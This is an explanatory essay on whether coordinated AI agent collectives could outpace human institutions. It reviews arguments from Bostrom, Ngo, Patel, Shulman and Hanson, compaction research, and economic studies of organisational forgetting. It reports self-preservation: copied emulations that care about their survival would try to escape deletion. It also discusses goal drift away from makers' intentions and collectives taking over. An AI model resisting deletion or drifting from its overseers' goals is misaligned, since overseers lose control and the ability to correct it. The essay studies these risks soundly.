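# Could coordinated AI agents outpace human institutions?

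## What is the claim that machine collectives would outpace human institutions?

One argument about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence is that a large number of AI systems working together could overtake firms, governments and other human organisations, even if no single system were much cleverer than a capable person. Proponents start from familiar weaknesses of human groups. People forget, quarrel, lose sight of their goals and take decades to train. Proponents argue that software has these weaknesses to a much smaller degree or not at all.

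### The terms

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text and produce text in response. A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model's *context* is its working memory: the text it can read at a given moment, such as its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. An *agent* is a model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a code editor, sees the result, and chooses again.

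Because the weights are a file, a company can run them many times at once, and each resulting agent is a *copy*. Copies have the same weights but can behave differently because their contexts differ. For example, one may have spent the morning reading a tax code while another repaired a payroll system. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributes all differences between agents to context, the underlying model, and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

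A *machine collective* is many agents that share information or divide work towards a result. It could be forty agents looking for faults in the same software or, more speculatively, millions running a company. An *institution* is a lasting human arrangement of roles and rules, such as a firm, a court, a ministry or a market. An *organisation* is an institution with members, such as a ministry but not a market.

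### The argument and its closest source

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines keep what they learn and can pass it on to one another.
2. Copies of one model share their goals, so they do not quarrel.
3. Those goals stay fixed.
4. Machines run fast and multiply fast.
5. Therefore machine collectives would outpace human organisation.

Most of this claim already appears in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Bostrom lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have. He imagines a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He points out that software can fill all the available hardware with copies, whereas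 a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. He also notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs ten million times faster. Finally, he describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the coordination problems that arise when members want different things.

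Bostrom defines the copy clan as having a common goal. He describes the problems that such a group would avoid, but leaves open whether copies of a real model would still share a single goal once they were doing different jobs. Fixed goals are not among his ten advantages. The closest is hardware reliability, since microprocessors do not tire after hours or decay after decades as brains do, but a machine with reliable hardware can still drift from its task. He also says that minds must store what they know in a standard format to share memories, so not just any two machines could do it.

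### Three meanings of "outpace"

The word "outpace" in the conclusion covers at least three things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

One way to outpace an institution is to *finish tasks sooner*. Suppose a company has to check forty thousand old invoices for a tax error. Five accountants would need months. A thousand agents with forty invoices each might finish in an afternoon. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, mentions a real case in which a 500,000-line codebase was translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

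Another is *deciding sooner*, which means reaching a choice that binds the group. Suppose a town's only bus operator goes bankrupt. The council has to call a meeting, hear objections and vote, while a collective that manages transport for a private company could compare the alternatives and sign a contract within the hour. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is largely about this kind of gap. It warns that rapid AI progress would create problems on a much shorter timescale than human institutions are designed for, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

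Institutions can respond at once to events they have foreseen, though. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop of the American chain Target. An employee can react as quickly as any individual would. The company as a whole does no new thinking at that moment, because it wrote its procedures and put an employee on the spot months or years earlier. The delay appears when something happens that no rule covers.

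The remaining sense is *adapting sooner*, which means changing how the group works when circumstances change. When a hospital network learns that a standard dose is dangerous for some patients, it has to rewrite its guidelines, retrain its staff and then check whether they still follow the old practice. A collective of prescribing agents could receive the correction overnight, in the instructions that every copy reads. Genewein and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which developers train a specialist on many lifetimes' worth of simulated or replayed experience and then run as many copies as the work requires. They consider it plausible that the cultural evolution of very advanced AI systems (change in what a population knows and does through learning, copying and selective retention) would eventually be much faster than the human kind, because people have to share what they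 know through speech and writing, which are slow.

A collective of agents could work quickly but be slow to correct its mistakes. A thousand agents that check invoices in an afternoon may all misread the same clause, and they will keep misreading it until someone changes their instructions or weights.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

To finish sooner, a group of AI agents needs little more than speed, numbers, and work that can be divided into separate parts. The agents checking invoices do not have to agree on anything beyond the job or remember the previous day's work.

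A machine collective's ability to decide sooner than a human institution depends partly on shared goals. If its members want different things, bargaining takes up some of the time they save, although a group that talks a thousand times faster than a committee can bargain a great deal and still decide sooner. A collective could also avoid the problem by letting one agent decide for all the others, which requires obedience more than agreement.

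How soon AI agents can adapt depends mainly on memory. A copy of an agent that loses a lesson when its context ends must learn it again, and a thousand such copies must each relearn it separately.

None of the three requires fixed goals. A collective whose goals drift can still act faster than a ministry, even if it pursues something its makers didn't intend. Fixed goals matter for a further conclusion, that a machine collective could hold to one plan for years while its human opponents changed governments and lost interest. They are also in some tension with adaptation. The collective is supposed to revise its methods constantly without ever changing its purposes, so it needs a way to allow the first kind of change and prevent the second, and the premises don't include one.

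The argument also has an unstated premise that the gain from adding members outweighs the extra work of keeping them informed and out of each other's way. Genewein and colleagues accept that on a fixed budget, a larger collective eventually faces growing friction and communication overhead. They add that even researchers who exist only as software and work at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of physical experiments.

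### From copied minds to "collective AGI"

The idea is older than language models. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* cites 1994 work by the economist Robin Hanson on what would happen to an economy in which people could copy minds. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of copied brain simulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

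Bostrom named the general idea "collective superintelligence". *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, reports that he defined it as a system of many smaller intellects that together far exceed any present cognitive system across many very general domains. He distinguished it from "speed superintelligence", which does what a human mind does but faster, and "quality superintelligence", which does things that human minds in practice cannot. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a collective is especially good at tasks that split into parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises the existing ones better. The summary also gives an example in which extra members help little. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one.

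Six years later, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo brought the idea closer to how people actually build AI. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) described a "collective AGI", a group of artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that cooperate roughly as people do. An AGI is a system about as capable as a person across most mental work. Developers might train many agents together from the start, or they might train one and copy it to get more useful work done, then let the copies share knowledge so that they work more efficiently. Ngo compared this to how humans took over the world from chimpanzees. No single human was clever enough to do that alone, so it took millions of humans and a culture accumulated over generations.

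Ngo supports the argument much more cautiously than this comparison suggests. He thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single system of equal intelligence, since its members might pursue different goals, though he allowed that competition among them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. He also thought collectives were more flexible, because a group can redesign its own norms and channels of communication more easily than a mind can redesign itself. In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, referred him to an argument that AGI would drastically increase economies of scale. Ngo replied that he expected differences in intelligence between AI systems to be so large that changes in coordination costs would hardly matter. If he is right, a machine collective might still outpace human institutions, but it would do so because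 of its members' intelligence, and the premises about memory and harmony would be secondary.

### Patel's automated firm

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* is far more confident in its prose, though Patel says at the start that he is only 25% sure it "roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It assumes that AI can do basically anything a person can do and fills every job in a company, including the top one. It then asks what follows from having an entirely digital workforce. Patel answers that such workers can copy, merge, scale, distil and evolve.

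A firm that can copy its AI workers is no longer limited by hiring. It could make a million copies of an AI equivalent to one outstanding engineer, each with the same tacit knowledge, and it could duplicate an entire team that works well together. Patel expects management to change even more than labour. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and conduct every negotiation, with one coherent view of the business. Patel writes that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which people who act on someone else's behalf also pursue their own interests.

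With merging, a central model, which he calls "mega-Sundar", would keep sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing what they had learned through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the weights. He expects miscommunication to almost disappear. He draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who treats societies as collective brains whose inventiveness depends on how freely information moves through them, and adds that a firm with millions of AI workers would have both better communication and a larger population to invent things. In a footnote, though, he says it may be better to make agents communicate in discrete symbols, because a narrow channel forces the sender to work out what matters.

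Once filling a role costs only the computation it uses, rare talent becomes cheap, and the money goes to whatever roles justify enormous amounts of thinking. Patel thinks the chief executive is one such role. He suggests Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for mega-Sundar, its AI chief executive, which would simulate the competition regulator's response to an acquisition and then evaluate a thousand alternative strategies. Cheaper specialists for lower roles would come from distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce what a larger one does. He expects these specialists to differ in their skills but share most of their factual knowledge, because facts take up so little room.

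Patel considers evolution the most profound difference between automated and human firms. He borrows the essayist Gwern Branwen's point that successful companies do not reproduce, because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An automated firm could be a template for new firms, which would inherit its culture and working methods intact.

Patel starts from Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist to save on the costs of dealing through the market, and that they grow as their internal costs fall. Automated firms should therefore grow much larger than today's. He does not predict that one firm would take over the economy, because internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profit and loss provide, and a company that grows too large may start to optimise for something its customers do not want. He also argues that although automation would remove conflicts of interest inside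 the firm, one would remain between managers, who would know everything, and the shareholders they answer to, who would know, as now, "roughly nothing".

The essay is most convincing when it argues that machine collectives would adapt sooner, since merging and evolving both spread improvements. It is less convincing on loyalty. Copying explains why the workers would resemble one another, but not why they would care about Google's bottom line, and if a manager had a slightly wrong idea of its job, a million copies would share the mistake. The evolving firm also fits poorly with the premise of fixed goals, because if markets select among its descendants, the survivors will pursue whatever helped them survive.

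### Human organisations as the opponent

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* argues that human groups are already constructed intelligences that routinely outperform individuals, and that history is full of attempts to build and control them. The article names several ways groups gain this advantage. Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. Teaching somebody a method takes less effort than letting them discover it. Specialists can together produce what none of them could make alone. Members of a group catch each other's mistakes, and when many people estimate the same quantity, their random errors tend to cancel out.

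The experiments that the article collects mostly support this. In a 1932 study, groups of four solved logical and verbal puzzles far more often than individuals did, and on the problems that nobody could solve, the person who rejected a wrong suggestion was usually not the person who had made it. A 2010 study found that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and that this had more to do with the members' ability to coordinate than with their average or highest intelligence. But in a 1952 experiment with games of "twenty questions", groups of four did no better than pairs. These experiments tested small groups on short puzzles, so the results may not carry over to large institutions such as ministries. AI Impacts calls its survey preliminary and incomplete.

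People disagree about how far to take the comparison. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, because Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any present human group. A commenter on the AI Impacts article is harsher, arguing that share prices often jump when a company dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had seen the mistake for years while the company persisted in it. The reply there is that such competence is relative, so a company may look foolish beside a market, which draws on many more minds, but people can still learn from past attempts to constrain organisations more capable than themselves.

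Even on the limited reading, the fair comparison is between groups. A thousand agents beating one clerk is very weak evidence of how they would do against a tax office, which has a division of labour, an archive and ways of catching errors. Some advantages of human groups should pass easily to machines, especially teaching that takes little effort. Others depend on differences between members. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to diversity through specialisation, and they leave open how far a collective built from one model can gain from such diversity.

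Their own standard for superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. No ministry or corporation is coordinated that well, so a machine collective could outpace real institutions long before it met this standard. Real institutions can also use agents themselves. Anthropic expects some to become hybrids of people and AI, and others to end up with no people where agents are faster or cheaper.

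## Do machine collectives forget less than human organisations?

The argument's first premise is that machines keep what they learn and can pass it on to one another. How far this holds depends on where an agent stores what it learns, because some storage lasts indefinitely and some is cleared when the agent stops working.

### Where an agent's knowledge sits

An agent's knowledge can sit in its weights, in its context or in external files. Developers change the weights through training, in which the model repeatedly tries to predict text or complete tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards better answers. This gives the model broad knowledge, such as grammar, chemistry and several programming languages. The knowledge doesn't fade with disuse, so a model that nobody has asked about medieval Latin for a year can still read it. But further training can damage this knowledge, because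 the same weights serve many skills, and an adjustment that helps with new material can spoil an old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

As an agent works, each instruction, tool result and intermediate thought goes into its context, and the agent can use this information immediately without any training. But a context has a maximum length, and its contents are lost when the run ends unless the agent or its scaffolding saves them elsewhere.

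External files are notes, databases and other documents that an agent writes to disk with a tool. They outlast the run, and other agents can read them. In July 2026, for example, agents left notes for their successors. A file doesn't decay, but it helps only if a later agent opens it and the earlier agent wrote down what matters. If an agent spends three hours finding out why a payment system fails on the last day of each month but records only "payments fixed", later agents can't learn the cause from the file.

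Suppose one of a thousand agents checking invoices notices that a certain supplier writes the month before the day. The other 999 share its weights but not its context, so they will go on misreading the supplier's dates until the first agent puts a warning in a file they all read or a developer trains the model on the discovery.

### Hinton's case for shared weights

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped to develop neural networks, has made the best-known argument that machines are far better than people at sharing what they learn. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that a digital computer keeps the program separate from the machine, so exactly the same model can run on many machines and survive the loss of any of them. Hinton calls such a model immortal. A low-power analogue computer instead exploits the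 quirks of its own circuits, much as a brain does. What it learns works only on those circuits and is lost when they fail, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A younger analogue computer can learn from an older one only by mimicking its outputs, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process".

Digital models have another way to share knowledge, which works as follows.

1. A developer runs many copies of one model on different computers.
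2. Each copy receives different data.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change to absorb the data it has seen.
4. The copies exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average.
5. The copies are identical again, and each now has weights that reflect everybody's data.

In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" this way. People mostly have to use language, and Stellar Moments, a website that summarises talks, reports his estimate that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits. It also reports his analogy of a thousand university students who each take one course and after a few years all know the content of all thousand courses.

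At 100 bits a sentence, a trillion bits is 10 billion sentences. If each sentence takes five seconds to say, that makes 50 billion seconds, or about 1,600 years of talking without a break.

Hinton's figure varies from talk to talk. In another talk, also summarised by Stellar Moments, the copies share a billion bits, which is ten million times as much as a sentence. By the same arithmetic, people would have to talk for about 19 months to share that much. The abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol describes digital models as "millions of times" more efficient than people at sharing information. These are rough illustrations, and a thousandfold difference between them doesn't change Hinton's conclusion, because 19 months is still a very long time to talk.

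### Bits exchanged and lessons learned

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the number of bits exchanged doesn't measure how much was learned. The trillion in Hinton's example comes from the number of connections in the model, so it would be the same whether the copies had read an encyclopaedia or a shopping list.

The size of a copy's update can overstate what the copy has learned. When a copy reads that a bridge has closed for repairs, its proposed update may change every weight in the model and take a trillion bits or more to send, although the lesson would fit in one sentence. Copies that read similar material will also propose similar changes, and the average of a thousand near-identical changes contains little more information than one of them. The figure of 100 bits a sentence, however, understates how much a person can learn from a sentence. An accountant who hears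 that a supplier has gone bankrupt may revise a dozen forecasts by combining the news with a great deal of existing knowledge.

A fairer test would compare how much each group's work improves after an hour of sharing, which can't be inferred from the size of the messages. Hinton's better evidence is the breadth of existing chatbots, which he says can learn thousands of times more than any one person. No human organisation has a member who has read that widely, and developers make such models partly by averaging across copies.

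Averaging also requires the copies to have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of connections, so that a given weight does the same job in each of them. This is why Hinton describes identical agents. In ordinary training, the copies average their changes after every small batch of data, which keeps their weights from diverging. Two models from rival companies cannot average their changes. They have to exchange text, or one has to learn by imitating the other's outputs, which is the slow method that Hinton attributes to mortal computers. A machine collective built from several companies' models would therefore share what it learns much as people do, although its members would read and write faster.

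Even identical copies don't normally average their weights while they work. The procedure Hinton describes takes place during training. Once a company releases a model, it usually leaves the weights unchanged until the next version, so its agents have to rely on contexts and files to retain what they learn.

### What agents lose on long jobs

Agents now work on single tasks for hours, and the record of what they have done can outgrow the context window. Their accuracy can drop even before the window is full. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measurements by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as contexts grew longer, even though all the relevant information was still there. The range is too wide to predict the loss on any particular job, but the measurements suggest that an agent can fail to use information in its context.

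The usual remedy is *compaction*. The agent pauses while a model summarises the work so far, then continues with the summary in place of the full history. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), widely used coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rely on this method. The same study found that the length and content of summaries become less stable as contexts grow, so nobody can predict what will be lost. Compaction can also shorten the most recent work as much as the oldest, and the agent then spends time rediscovering what it had just learned. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes a partial fix, keeping a short stretch of the latest interaction word for word alongside the summary.

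Losses can build up over repeated summaries. *RECAP* (2026) points out that on a long task each new summary covers the previous summary plus what has happened since, so a detail from the first hour has to survive every later summary. If a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten.

The timing of compaction also matters. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common rules. Some systems wait until the context is almost full, by which time old or mistaken material has affected the agent's work for many steps. Others compact at fixed intervals, which can interrupt an agent halfway through a subtask and erase information it still needs.

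A summary can also add errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) observes that after compaction an agent can't tell its own plans from facts it learned from its surroundings. For example, an agent might guess that the March invoices use the old tax rate and intend to check. If the summary includes the guess but not the intention to check, the agent will treat the guess as established. The study surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps, which are prone to this confusion. It proposes splitting each summary into entries and deleting any that are supported by neither the agent's tool outputs nor the previous summary.

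Tests of finished work suggest that compaction does less harm than all this implies. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) collected long runs in which agents had succeeded, compacted the context at various points, and had agents finish the job from the compacted version. When the compaction came later in the run, agents did worse on search tasks but better on coding tasks. One explanation is that progress on a coding task survives in the code, while progress on a search task consists of findings that may exist only in the context. Every task was solvable, since agents had already completed it, but an agent could fail the second attempt by chance rather than because of compaction.

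*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods of compaction, using four leading models from earlier in 2026 on three sets of long tasks. No method consistently beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work, not even one that saved the entire earlier context to a file. Perhaps the summaries already contained what the agents needed, or perhaps the agents failed to look in the file when they should have. Compaction may also work better on benchmarks than in real work, as the title suggests. A benchmark task usually has a clear statement and a definite end, whereas a year in a tax office involves many small facts that seem unimportant until somebody needs one.

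Developers can train models to write better summaries, and both *RECAP* and *CompactionRL* try to do this. *RECAP* explains that it's difficult because the training signal is whether the whole task succeeded. A task may include several compactions and hundreds of actions, so it's hard to tell which summaries helped or hurt the result.

### Why the weights lag behind

Agents would need much less compaction if they could learn on the job as people do. Researchers call this *continual learning*, which means updating a model's weights while it is in use without erasing its older skills. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases those skills. Developers can reduce it by mixing old material into the new training data, which takes extra computation, or by freezing most of the weights and training a small add-on, which limits how much the model can change.

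Recent work on compaction is indirect evidence that continual learning is not yet reliable. *Slipstream* calls compaction the dominant approach in recent agent frameworks, and developers would have little reason to put so much effort into summaries if their agents could safely write each day's lessons into their weights. Patel's automated firm, in which a central model sends out copies and then reabsorbs what they learned, would need reliable continual learning to merge those lessons through the weights.

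A slower way for companies to preserve what their agents learn is to train the next model on records of millions of jobs. Every copy of that model will then start with the lessons. This may take months, and customers may refuse to let a developer train on confidential work. Even so, no human organisation can give every new recruit the experience of all their predecessors on their first day.

### How fast organisations forget

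Organisations also lose what they have learned, and economists have tried to measure how quickly. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied the L-1011 TriStar airliner, of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Aircraft factories usually become more efficient with practice, and at first Lockheed did too. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Labour per aircraft then rose again, although Lockheed was still gaining experience by the usual measure, the number of aircraft built so far.

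Benkard replaced that count with a stock of experience that can shrink:

E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E(t) is the firm's experience at the start of month t, q(t − 1) is the number of aircraft it finished in the month before, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the firm forgets nothing. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96. At that rate, a factory that built nothing would keep 61% of its experience after twelve months (0.96¹²) and lose half in about 17 months. Given his estimate of how experience reduces labour, a year's halt would add about 36% to the hours needed for the next aircraft.

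Benkard considered other explanations for the rise in labour hours per aircraft. A strike took place at the end of 1977, but hours reached their second peak more than two years later, in March 1980. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when it was high. Part of the rise came from a new model with a shorter fuselage. Benkard estimated that experience with one version counted for only about 70% as much in building the other, so the first of the new aircraft needed about 25% more labour than an old one would have.

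The likely reason for the rest is that Lockheed's knowledge was mostly in its workers. Output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and workers laid off in a slump often didn't return. The union contract made this worse. Senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Benkard had no records of individual workers and so couldn't separate what workers forgot from what was lost when they left.

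Fast-food restaurants seem to lose knowledge even faster. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as the stores gained experience, but they quickly lost the knowledge behind the saving. Benkard describes his own retention estimate as much higher than the one for the pizza stores.

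Estimates of how quickly American shipyards lost knowledge in the Second World War vary so much that all these figures need some caution. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter post by kingcnut, quotes the researcher César Hidalgo as saying that a 1990 study by Argote, Beckman and Epple put the loss at 15% to 25% a month and that Peter Thompson later reduced it to between 3% and 6%. A yard that lost 15% a month would have 14% of its knowledge left after a year, while one that lost 3% would have 69%. Thompson's own paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), says that the true rate "may well be zero". He used new data, built from records in the National Archives, to allow for changes in the mix of ships that the yards were building.

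Each ambulance call can be matched to a particular paramedic, so researchers can separate the effects of individual forgetting from those of staff departures. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They found that staff turnover contributed twice as much to organisational forgetting as the decay of individual skills did.

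New arrivals can lower a group's average experience even when nobody leaves. López and Suñé, in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, recorded 225 shifts on a line where workers cut salted codfish with a mechanical saw. The line normally had about three permanent employees, but in the busy season the firm expanded it to six to ten people, many of them temporary. The newcomers worked cautiously near the blade, and López and Suñé concluded that hiring them had diluted the line's knowledge and reduced its productivity. They note that Darr, Argote and Epple had suspected turnover of causing forgetting in the pizza stores but couldn't confirm it.

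A machine collective largely avoids this kind of loss. Every copy starts with the same weights, so adding copies doesn't dilute general skill and stopping one doesn't remove it. But an agent whose context disappears at the end of a run loses any local knowledge it didn't write down. The two kinds of loss can't be compared on a common scale, because Benkard measured labour hours over years and the compaction studies measured finished tasks over hours. Still, machines seem to lose less of their general skill than firms do, and seem much worse at remembering recent events.

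### What written records preserve

Machine collectives and human organisations both try to make up for what they forget by writing things down. David and Brachet argue that a firm that doesn't record its experience may suffer twice, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories and new staff have nothing to learn from. But Argote (2013) notes in *Organizational Forgetting* that records can go missing, and that technologies become obsolete and social networks decay.

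Much of what a skilled group knows is never written down. Benkard quotes the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who wrote that organisations remember a routine "largely by exercising it". The 36 pizza stores all held franchises from the same corporation and presumably had access to the same official methods, yet what a store learned through practice reached other stores only if they had the same owner. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, a study of pizza restaurants in Texas, similarly found that owners' experience helped a restaurant survive if they had gained it nearby, but not if they had gained it far away. The study's explanation is that an owner's knowledge is largely tacit, meaning hard to put into words, and specific to a place, whereas a franchisor usually writes its lessons down and should be able to use them anywhere.

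AI agents have two advantages over human organisations in retaining knowledge. Copying an agent's weights also copies its tacit skill, which a manual cannot capture. And because agents act by producing text and calling tools, their scaffolding can log every step automatically, whereas a factory has no comparable record of how its best welder holds the torch. These logs can include steps that a busy person would never think to record.

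A complete log is still a poor substitute for memory if nobody knows where to look in it. The agents with their full earlier context on disk gained no consistent advantage from it, and a collective of a thousand agents would produce a thousand such logs a day. A person or an agent has to decide which entries matter to the others, which requires the same judgement as writing a summary and can go wrong in the same ways.

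### When forgetting helps

Perfect retention wouldn't always be an advantage. MIT Sloan's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually costs a firm valuable knowledge, from intentional forgetting, which can help it by removing knowledge it shouldn't keep. Benkard's interviews suggest how trying to preserve experience can hurt a firm. Aircraft executives told him that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set productivity back by upsetting workers' routines. Companies therefore kept their existing processes for as long as possible, which protected their experience but delayed better methods.

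Agents benefit from forgetting too. Stale and mistaken material in a long context makes their work worse, which is one reason to compact the context before it is full. The coding agents in *CompAct-Bench* did better after later compactions. A wrong entry in a shared file is easy to delete, and every agent that reads the file afterwards gets the corrected version.

Outdated knowledge in the weights is much harder to remove. When the hospital network's prescribing agents receive a corrected dose overnight, the old dose is still in their weights, and an agent whose summary leaves out the correction may start prescribing it again. A human hospital eventually loses this kind of outdated knowledge as the doctors who learned it retire.

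## Do copies of one model argue less, and does that help them?

An organisation that remembers everything can still waste time on quarrels. Departments compete for the same budget, and managers protect projects that ought to close. The argument's second premise is that copies of one model would avoid this because they share their goals. But copies might want different things once they have different jobs, and even copies that want the same thing might work badly together.

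### The principal-agent problem

Economists call a person who wants something done the principal and the person who does it for them the agent. This use of "agent" is much older than the one in AI. The principal-agent problem is hard to solve because the agent has their own interests and usually knows more about the work than the principal. Suppose a woman hires a manager to run her restaurant in another city. She wants profit. He does too, because it keeps him employed, but he also wants short evenings and a job for his cousin. If takings fall in March, she can't easily tell whether he was lazy or the weather was bad.

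She could pay an accountant to check the books or give the manager a bonus for a profitable year. The accountant costs money, and the bonus may tempt the manager to put off repairing the kitchen. Large firms have this problem at every level, because shareholders rely on directors, directors on managers and managers on staff. Much of what people dislike about bureaucracy, such as expense claims and approvals, exists to limit this problem.

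An owner might not need to watch a manager who was a copy of her, as long as they both wanted the same outcome. This is why Patel's automated firm fills its middle management with copies of the chief executive. But if the owner mainly wants money for herself, her copy will want money for itself, and they will disagree about who keeps it.

### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper on copied brain simulations describes how copies might escape the principal-agent problem, though it doesn't use that term. These simulations, called emulations, would reproduce particular human brains closely enough to do those people's jobs. They would presumably start with human desires, including the desire to go on living. Shulman therefore defines a superorganism by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

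That willingness would make them more productive. People are only sometimes rested and interested enough to do their best work. An operator could save an emulation in its best state, start a copy of it whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The operator could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted, but emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

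Copying would also make trust easier to establish. An operator could put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly. Every later copy would start with the loyalties the tests revealed. Because experience might change a copy's values, members would agree to deletion after a limited time. The restaurant owner has no comparable way to test a manager repeatedly before she hires him.

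Shulman expects competition to make superorganisms more common. If anyone can copy workers, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of hardware, and then a modest advantage in productivity lets superorganisms outbid everyone else for computing time. Superorganisms could also take risks that individuals wouldn't. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism could replace its lost members on new hardware and treat their loss much like the routine deletion of copies. Trust among copies could also help keep the peace, since two rival states could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's territory and enforce a treaty.

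Some people might volunteer for such a life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives.

Developers of language models already start and stop copies all day, so they get the benefit of disposable workers without needing volunteers or a superorganism's loyalty. Shulman's separate claim that copies would also coordinate better than people drew the most criticism from the economist Robin Hanson.

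### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war. He doubts that shared values would produce those gains, because members whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. For example, two parents may both want their child picked up from school, but each may assume the other is going.

Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain. He takes Shulman to assume that values are like a small file that every part of a large mind could consult with almost no effort. Hanson suspects that values are mixed up with everything else a mind has learned. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may change their values along with their skills, and someone would have to find and correct the differences. He points out that successful species and organisations enforce a lot of loyalty within a single brain,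 team or firm, but much less across a whole species or nation.

Keeping every copy the same would also slow innovation. Suppose one copy spends a year on contract law and another on turbine design. There may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. The copy that is best on average at both jobs may also be much worse at each than a specialist. A superorganism that allows only brief copies of one central emulation would lose these specialists. Patel's plan to merge specialised copies back into one central model would face the same difficulty in combining what they have learned.

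Hanson doesn't think copies could coordinate effortlessly just by sharing values. He would get most of the gains from property rights, contracts and trade. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other minds, and applying the same rules among copies of one mind would take little extra effort.

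Hanson concedes that workers across some range of tasks would probably all be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a bit better for that reason. So the two men disagree mainly about scale. Hanson expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, while Shulman thinks groups of copies could dominate whole markets and perhaps combine under a single world authority. A commenter on Hanson's post adds that the content of the values matters more than whether the copies share them, because a group gains very little from agreement if every copy believes that the individual comes first.

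Unlike emulations, language models don't start from a human being's desires, and their instructions can give two copies different goals within seconds. These differences affect both arguments.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment, inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use, in which copies of one model received contradictory jobs. Three copies worked on the same Python software, which ran on a separate machine. Each copy had instructions to translate the software into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each Claude model it tested.

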